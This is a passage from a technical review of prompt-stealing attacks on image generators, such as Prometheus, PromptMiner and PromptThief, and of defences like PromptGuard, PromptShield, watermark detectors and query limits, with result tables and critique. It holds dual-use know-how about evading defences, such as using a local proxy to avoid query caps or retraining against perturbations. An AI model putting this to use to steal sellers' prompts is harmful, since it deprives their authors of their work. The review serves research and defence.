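| Main test on FLUX.2-klein | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.79 → 0.84 |
| Same prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Same prompts on SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.70 |
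| Older Qwen-2.5-VL, on FLUX.2-klein | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.82 |

In the main test, building on earlier prompts adds 0.04 or 0.05. Among measures that did not guide the search, OpenCLIP, a related image measure, rises by only 0.01 or 0.02, and DreamSim falls by 0.01 on every collection.

Most of the gain also disappears when another model renders the prompts. On these figures, the evolved prompts' advantage on other generators is at most 0.02 and sometimes zero, although Buchnick and colleagues conclude that it persists. This is the most relevant part of the experiment for an attacker with a local proxy, because the stolen prompt may have to work on a different model.

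In the last row, the older model had the better baseline on CLIP similarity in every collection but did worse on DreamSim. PromptEvolver added little to its results and slightly lowered the score on Lexica. The gain from search therefore depends on the model that writes the prompts, but not simply on how recent that model is. This complicates the idea that a stronger vision-language model makes search unnecessary.

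Buchnick and colleagues also asked 94 volunteers which of two images was closer to the target. PromptEvolver won 521 of 956 comparisons (54.5%), a modest preference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). It won 63% of comparisons on Lexica, but on CelebA people preferred the baseline by 108 to 84, even though CLIP similarity rose there by 7.8%, the largest relative gain in the main test. The search evidently improved something in the portraits that CLIP measures but that matters little to people.

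A prompt can also become less useful to a thief as it reproduces the image more accurately. For a photograph of a lorry, PromptEvolver's final prompt included the licence plate "EX52 XRT", which helps to reproduce that lorry but would be unwanted in a template for other pictures. Buchnick and colleagues measure how similar the images are and how fluent the text is, but not whether the prompt works with a new subject.

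Feedback seems to help PromptEvolver only by selecting prompts. When Buchnick and colleagues gave the vision-language model the images generated from both parent prompts, to show what each prompt got wrong, CLIP similarity on COCO was 0.827, compared with 0.829 without the images. Selection also can't supply a detail that no candidate mentions. In one run, the original picture showed a man in an untied bow tie, but no prompt mentioned that it was untied, and the generator drew it tied.

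### Separating feedback from better guesses

PromptMiner's ablation shows how much each phase adds. The scores below are CLIP similarity to the target. SDXL-Turbo generated both the target images and the trial images.

| Version | Flickr | Lexica |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP caption | 0.808 | 0.749 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.859 | 0.832 |
| Search only, starting from a BLIP caption | 0.891 | 0.889 |
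| Both | 0.910 | 0.911 |

Search alone produces most of the gain, and reinforcement learning adds about 0.02. Reinforcement learning may still be worthwhile, since SBERT similarity on Lexica rose from 0.559 to 0.591 when Li and colleagues combined the two. Using a larger vision-language model in the search made little difference. CLIP similarity was 0.911 with a 2-billion-parameter model, 0.910 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.917 with GPT-4o.

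These scores come from favourable conditions. The test uses the same generator for the target and trial images, and it reports CLIP similarity, the same measure it optimises. The trial images may also have shared the target's seed. Images generated from plain BLIP captions had LPIPS distances of only 0.41 to 0.47 on COCO, closer to what Mächtle and colleagues found with the same seed (about 0.4) than with a new one (about 0.7). This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of images differ.

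The DiffusionDB test by Li and colleagues, which used SDXL-Turbo as the proxy, is closer to the situation Prometheus is meant for. PromptMiner's CLIP similarity was 0.863, well above CLIP Interrogator's 0.803. But it barely beat the best baseline on the two measures it did not optimise: 0.622 against 0.627 on LPIPS (lower is better) and 0.545 against 0.544 on SBERT similarity. This test therefore gives little evidence that feedback from a proxy improved anything except the score PromptMiner optimised.

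Mallick and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch more directly by generating Lexica targets with one model and rendering the recovered prompts with another. PROVE had higher DINO similarity than PromptMiner in both directions, 0.645 against 0.593 and 0.641 against 0.615. When one model did both, the two methods tied on FLUX.1-dev and were 0.015 apart on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The wider gap between mismatched models suggests that PromptMiner's prompts fit their generator a little too closely, though two small comparisons can't establish this.

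*The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* reports a larger benefit when the feedback comes from the victim model. It compares PromptThief with and without the search on Lexica images, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the victim.

| Version | CLIP similarity (images) | Text similarity (STS) | Style Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Untrained model with search | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
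| Trained model | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Trained model with search | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The search raises CLIP similarity by about 0.1 with or without the training. It also raises text similarity, which it cannot measure during an attack. Some of that gain probably doesn't come from the generated images, because the search combines ten answers and accepts the most frequent modifiers without testing them. A version that combined ten answers without generating images would separate the effect of combining answers from the effect of image feedback.

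The full PromptThief attack matches PromptStealer on wording, with an STS of 0.69, but its images are much closer to the targets (0.89 against 0.75). When the subject is changed, its Style Similarity stays between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0.41 to 0.43 for CLIP Interrogator, the best of the other methods. This is the clearest evidence here that feedback can recover a reusable style, although PromptThief's training on Lexica may explain part of its lead. PromptThief does less well on realistic photographs, where it tends to reduce a detailed description of the light to "cinematic lighting". Its advantage over CLIP Interrogator also disappeared when Stable Diffusion 1.4 supplied the feedback for an attack on DALL·E 3, as the last section showed.

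### No common test with Prometheus

None of these four papers runs Prometheus. Li and colleagues cite it and object that its phrase list depends on a large collection of existing prompts. The direct comparisons come from Zhao and colleagues, who ran BLIP, CLIP Interrogator, PromptStealer, PH2P and GPT-4o on the same images as Prometheus.

PromptMiner's 0.921 on Lexica, PromptThief's 0.89 and Prometheus's 0.901 on market images do not show which attack is best, because the targets, generators and perhaps the versions of CLIP differ. Among the methods in this section, only PromptMiner and PROVE have been compared on the same images.

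| Method | Proposes candidates | Accepts | Computes the score on | Access to victim model | Images per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Captions and a fixed list of phrases | Each phrase that improves the match by more than 0.005 | An image from a local proxy | None | 201 |
| PromptMiner | A tuned captioning model, then edits by a vision-language model | The five best prompts | A generated image | Finished images, or a proxy instead | About 200 |
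| PromptThief | A vision-language model trained on Lexica | The best subject, frequent modifiers, then greedy additions | The style of a generated image | Finished images | 30 to 67 |
| PromptEvolver | A vision-language model that combines and edits prompts | The ten best prompts in each generation | The average of three generated images | Finished images, or a proxy instead | 180 |
| PromptEvolver's baseline | A vision-language model that writes 60 prompts | The single best prompt | The average of three generated images | Finished images, or a proxy instead | 180 |
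| PROVE | A vision-language model and an object detector | Claims that match a crop about as well as its label | Crops of the target image | None | 0 |

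## Defences and their limits

A seller has to display a picture to attract buyers, but can alter it before publishing, show fewer pictures, or prepare to prove a theft afterwards. The company that runs the victim model can also limit how many images a customer generates, or charge more for them.

### Why query limits miss a local search

*The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* shows how prices can deter an attacker. At its estimated prices for prompts and Midjourney images, an attacker can make at most 665 queries before buying the prompt becomes cheaper. Raising the price of images or capping their number would lower that limit.

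Neither measure affects Prometheus, which sends no queries to the victim model. It generates its 201 trial images on the attacker's own graphics card, so no service can count them, charge for them or refuse them. The victim service also has no log of these trials to check for signs of a search, such as the same prompt submitted repeatedly with a different phrase added each time.

Even against attacks that query the victim, a cap on queries could also restrict honest customers. PromptThief needs only 30 to 67 images per target, and an honest customer may need as many to develop a prompt. The cap might still push some attackers onto a proxy and weaken their results, since PromptThief lost its lead over CLIP Interrogator when its feedback came from an older model. The larger seeds that Mächtle and colleagues propose don't help against Prometheus either, because it doesn't involve recovering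 the seed.

### Noise, grids and watermarks

Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of altering the published picture, using the 24 market images and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the proxy. They added random noise, cut the picture into a 4 × 4 puzzle with slightly displaced pieces, or covered it with the repeated text "@watermark". Sellers on PromptBase already use the puzzle effect and text watermarks. The table also includes PromptGuard, a defence that Zhao and colleagues designed against their own attack.

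| Defence | CLIP similarity (images) | LPIPS | SBERT similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 0.625 | 0.799 | 62.5% |
| Random noise | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.795 | 58.3% |
| Puzzle grid | 0.882 | 0.659 | 0.799 | 61.1% |
| Text watermark | 0.829 | 0.735 | 0.788 | 41.7% |
| PromptGuard | 0.824 | 0.664 | 0.774 | 27.8% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the three simple alterations have only a minor effect, which is true of the noise and the grid but not of the text watermark. With the noise, the attack had one fewer success out of 24. The text watermark reduced the number of successes by five, or a third, and lowered CLIP similarity almost as much as PromptGuard did. The average SBERT similarity fell by only 0.011, so a large part of the drop in the success rate is again due to the threshold being close to the average.

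The watermark probably works better because it adds content. A captioning model may describe the lettering, and the trial images have no lettering to match it. But buyers see the lettering too. An attacker might also remove it with an image editor before starting the search, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

Noise raised the LPIPS distance by 0.150, far more than any other defence, but hardly changed the recovered text. One explanation is that Zhao and colleagues measured the distance to the noisy picture, which no clean generated image could match closely. The strength of the noise is unclear because the main text gives it the same limit as PromptGuard's perturbation, 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, while the appendix gives a standard deviation of 25. With that standard deviation, about three quarters of the pixel values would change by more than 8 levels.

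Li and colleagues tried the same three alterations against PromptMiner and found smaller effects. CLIP similarity fell from 0.911 to 0.903 with noise, 0.902 with the puzzle and 0.887 with the watermark. The puzzle affected the recovered wording most, lowering SBERT similarity from 0.591 to 0.561, while the watermark lowered it only to 0.583. LPIPS stayed at 0.420 with noise, so the large rise in the Prometheus test is probably not a general effect of noise on prompt recovery.

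### PromptGuard

PromptGuard changes the picture too slightly for a person to notice, but chooses each change for its effect on the attacker's models. With I for the original picture and I′ for the protected one, it solves:

minimise 0.5 · cos(B(I), B(I′)) + 0.5 · cos(C(I), C(I′)), with every pixel value of I′ within 8/255 of I

B is the captioning model BLIP's embedding of a picture, and C is the embedding from CLIP, which Prometheus uses to rank phrases. Lowering the two cosines moves the protected picture's embeddings away from the original's in both models. PromptGuard applies the methods of gradient-based inversion to the pixels instead of the prompt, following the gradient for 200 steps. If it succeeds, BLIP's captions describe something other than the visible picture, and CLIP ranks the phrases against the wrong content.

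An unaltered picture scores 1, and the optimisation levels off at about 0.45, where the CLIP and BLIP cosines add up to about 0.9. Zhao and colleagues report that BLIP accounts for most of the fall. If CLIP's cosine were still 0.8, BLIP's would be about 0.1. They attribute the difference to CLIP's much larger training set, which they say makes it robust. Another possibility is that the same small pixel changes have to lower both cosines, and the optimiser favours the changes that lower the score fastest.

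PromptGuard cut the success rate from 62.5% to 27.8%. SBERT similarity between the recovered and original prompts fell less, from 0.799 to 0.774, which is close to the average for GPT-4o's descriptions of the unprotected pictures. PromptGuard therefore removed roughly all of Prometheus's advantage over a plain description on this measure, but the recovered prompts still had much in common with the originals.

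The defence also requires the seller to know which models the attacker will use. When Zhao and colleagues ran Prometheus with a different captioning model, the defence did not work, and the attack's success rate was 67.9%. CLIP similarity, LPIPS and SBERT similarity were all slightly better for the attacker than in the undefended attack with the usual captioner.

The rise above 62.5% may reflect a better captioner rather than any help from PromptGuard. Zhao and colleagues report no score for the second captioner on unprotected pictures, so its success rate could even have been higher without PromptGuard. The 67.9% figure is also odd, because it matches no whole number of successes out of 24, or out of 72 if they averaged three runs. The other two unusual percentages, 61.1% and 27.8%, do fit 44 and 20 successes out of 72.

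This weakness is hard to repair because a seller must choose the perturbation before publishing the picture, while an attacker can save the picture and try a new captioning model months later. Zhao and colleagues say that future defences should break the link between a picture and its caption, whichever model writes the caption. This is difficult because buyers still have to recognise what the picture shows, and captioning models learn to describe what people see.

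### PromptShield

Shen and colleagues had already proposed a perturbation defence, PromptShield, alongside their own attack. It targets PromptStealer's modifier detector, the classifier that scores 7,672 phrases. They did not target the subject generator because a wrong subject is easier to notice than a missing modifier, and an attacker can correct it by hand, as they did with the dog's breed.

PromptShield takes the picture's true list of modifiers, deletes the artists' names, and adjusts the pixels until the classifier returns the shortened list. Shen and colleagues chose to delete artists' names because they strongly affect style and hiding them also protects the artists. The results below include people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how similar the regenerated pictures looked to the targets.

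| Measure | Unprotected | PromptShield |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of artist modifiers | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Similarity of all modifiers | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of images | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Human rating | 4.45 | 1.85 |

The artists' names almost disappeared, and people found the resulting pictures much less similar to the originals. But the attack recovered the modifiers as a whole far more accurately than before. Shen and colleagues suggest that the classifier has more capacity for other phrases when the picture contains less information about artists. A more direct explanation is that the shortened list still contains all the other correct modifiers, so the optimisation alters the picture to make the classifier predict them.

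One of their examples, whose original prompt described a big cat guarding a temple, supports this. PromptStealer failed to recover four artists' names from the protected picture that it had recovered from the unprotected one, but it found two phrases from the prompt that it had previously missed, "waterfalls" and "character art". It also returned the name of a fifth artist, Cory Loftis, whom the defence had evidently not classed as an artist. A seller who used PromptShield this way would hide artists' names but still reveal much of the rest of the prompt.

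This side effect is not inevitable. With another optimisation method, C&W, the similarity of all modifiers fell to 0.21 and that of artists to 0.13. Shen and colleagues call both perturbations invisible, but they report a mean squared error of 0.0007 for the main version and 0.08 for C&W. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.08 means a typical change of about 0.28, which would be visible. The C&W figure may therefore use another scale or contain a mistake.

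*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that perturbations meant to block edits can make the edited image follow the editor's prompt more closely.

Zhao and colleagues did not test PromptShield against Prometheus. They object that PromptShield assumes a trained modifier classifier, which Prometheus lacks, and full access to it. They add that many prompts name no artist, and that hiding artists leaves the other modifiers exposed. These last two objections apply only to the version that Shen and colleagues tested, since the method can target any of the 7,672 phrases. The need for access is a more serious problem, and PromptGuard shares it.

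Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They report that a perturbation designed for CLIP Interrogator worked well against that tool but not against PromptStealer. An attacker can also weaken PromptShield by retraining the classifier on protected pictures.

### Protecting only the valuable phrases

*The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* proposes a defence meant to make better use of a limited perturbation. It ignores the most common modifiers, which an attacker could guess anyway, and ranks the rest by how much each contributes to the image. It then alters the image to hide the highest-ranked modifiers.

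One version assumes full access to the attacker's classifier. With f_k(I′) for the score that the classifier gives to phrase k and c_k for the phrase's contribution, it minimises:

Σ c_k · [−log(1 − f_k(I′))], summed over the protected phrases

Each term is near zero when the classifier gives the phrase a score near zero, and grows quickly as the score approaches 1. The weights c_k focus the defence on influential phrases. A second version of the defence needs no access to the attacker's model. It generates a picture that lacks the protected features, then moves the seller's picture towards it in a compressed representation while keeping the altered picture visually similar to the original.

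The table gives results for the version with full access, on Lexica images made with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | CLIP similarity (images) | Text similarity (STS) | Style Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStealer, no defence | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| PromptStealer, protected pictures | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| PromptThief, no defence | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| PromptThief, protected pictures | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
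| PromptThief, retrained on protected pictures | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The defence has only a small effect on PromptThief, and retraining removes almost all of that effect. Retraining takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can reuse the retrained model on every picture with the same protection. The version of the defence without access to the attacker's model is no stronger overall. Against it, PromptThief scores 0.85 on CLIP similarity and has the same STS and Style Similarity as in the protected case above.

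The defence looks better on the phrases it was designed to protect. For PromptStealer, similarity on the valuable modifiers fell from 0.16 to 0.01 with full access, but only to 0.13 without it. However, 0.16 is already so low that there was little to protect. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* attributes the weak overall result to overlap in meaning, because an attacker can replace a hidden phrase with a similar visible one.

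The choice of phrases may also explain the low starting value. The defence discards at least the most frequent 10% of modifiers. PromptStealer can return only the 7,672 that occur more than ten times on Lexica, which are 9.88% of the distinct modifiers there. If the defence counts frequencies on the same collection, every phrase it protects is one that PromptStealer could never have returned. (The paper also gives 9.88% as the share of modifiers that PromptStealer recovers, apparently a misreading of this count.)

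### Showing fewer pictures

A seller can also make the attack harder by showing fewer images from each prompt. In a test by Shen and colleagues, PromptStealer received several images made from one prompt and combined the modifiers it found. Similarity of meaning rose from 0.70 to 0.77, and the human rating from 4.45 to 4.65. Picking one of the recovered prompts at random did not improve similarity of meaning, so the gain came from combining the modifiers.

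The number of pictures matters most for the weaker attacks. In the reuse tests by Zhao and colleagues, using three pictures in the same style instead of one raised CLIP Interrogator's success rate from 22.9% to 72.9%, while Prometheus gained only about eight percentage points. Plain BLIP captions did no better with three pictures, which suggests that having GPT-4o merge and rephrase the prompts does not by itself raise the success rate.

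Showing only one picture would therefore hinder an attacker with a basic tool more than an attacker using Prometheus. It would also make the prompt harder to sell, because buyers want to see that the style works with other subjects. An attacker may also find more pictures in the same style among the seller's other listings.

### Detecting a stolen prompt

A seller who cannot prevent prompt theft may want to prove it later. Zhao and colleagues mention PromptCARE, which verifies who owns a prompt, but do not test it because it does not stop recovery. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* proposes a watermark that should survive in images made from a stolen prompt.

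The paper describes this as embedding an invisible signature in the image's features. The procedure itself embeds nothing. A fixed network converts each image into a feature vector z, and a small detector learns to separate images that show the protected modifiers from images that don't. Its output is:

W(z) = σ(w · z + b)

Here w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The detector reports a watermark when W exceeds 0.5. It detects the seller's style, so work by an artist who arrived at the same style independently could also trigger it.

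The detector was right 95% of the time on images generated from PromptStealer's prompts and 89% of the time on images generated from PromptThief's. Cropping lowered the PromptThief figure to 77%, while changes in brightness, contrast and JPEG compression made little difference. These results support the claim that detection still works after ordinary editing.

Detection is much weaker against an attacker who trains to avoid it. Adding a penalty for triggering the detector to PromptThief's reward reduced the detector's accuracy from 89% to 71%, and a heavier penalty reduced it to 61%. Random guessing would score 50% on a balanced test. These results do not fit the paper's description of detection in its abstract as strong and consistent. The attacker needed the detector's output during training, so a seller could make evasion harder by keeping the detector private. The paper gives no similarity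 scores for the evasive attack, so it is unclear how much image quality the attacker gives up.

The two defences in the paper also interfere with each other. When sellers' pictures carried the adversarial perturbation, the watermark detector's accuracy fell to 39% for PromptStealer and 57% for PromptThief. One likely reason is that the detector's training set includes perturbed pictures as examples of pictures without a watermark.

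The paper also claims to prove that the verdict can change only if the features move by at least 2/‖w‖, but this bound is too large. The proof assumes that W must change by 0.5 to reverse the verdict, but an image that starts at W = 0.73 needs a change of only 0.23. The correct minimum distance is |w · z + b| / ‖w‖. At W = 0.73, this is about 1/‖w‖, half the stated guarantee, and it shrinks to zero for borderline images.

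For an accusation of theft, false alarms matter more than missed cases. The paper gives a formula for an upper limit on the false-alarm rate but does not report a value for it. Suppose a market displays 10,000 images, 10 of them made from a stolen prompt, and the detector catches 89% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 9 images made from the stolen prompt and about 500 that were not. Such flags could help a seller decide which listings to examine, but they would be poor evidence by themselves. The detector also cannot catch a thief who never publishes the images.

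### Terms of service and copyright

Marketplaces offer sellers some protection by contract. Their terms assign the rights in a prompt to its author, and according to Shen and colleagues a buyer does not acquire them. Zhao and colleagues report that PromptBase explicitly prohibits prompt stealing. Such rules give a marketplace grounds to remove a listing or close an account, but they are less useful against someone who never agreed to them or who sells the prompt elsewhere. PromptBase also responded to the attack reported by Shen and colleagues by launching a watermark editor for sellers.

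Copyright is a less certain defence. Shen and colleagues argue that prompts fit traditional copyright better than generated images do, because a person writes them. They cite a US Copyright Office decision not to register an artwork made with more than 600 rounds of prompting, because the prompting did not show enough human authorship. A seller may therefore have a better claim to the prompt than to the picture that advertises it. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2024 and described the law on AI-generated content as changing quickly.

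They conclude that prompt stealing infringes intellectual property rights, but their argument doesn't fully support this. Copyright generally protects a text's wording, not its style or the idea behind it, and many prompts consist largely of stock phrases such as "highly detailed". Prometheus builds its prompt from captions and a public list without seeing the seller's text, and often uses different words. A seller would have a stronger case if a rival's prompt repeated a long and unusual passage word for word. But marketplaces hide prompts until someone pays, so the seller might have to buy the rival's prompt to check.
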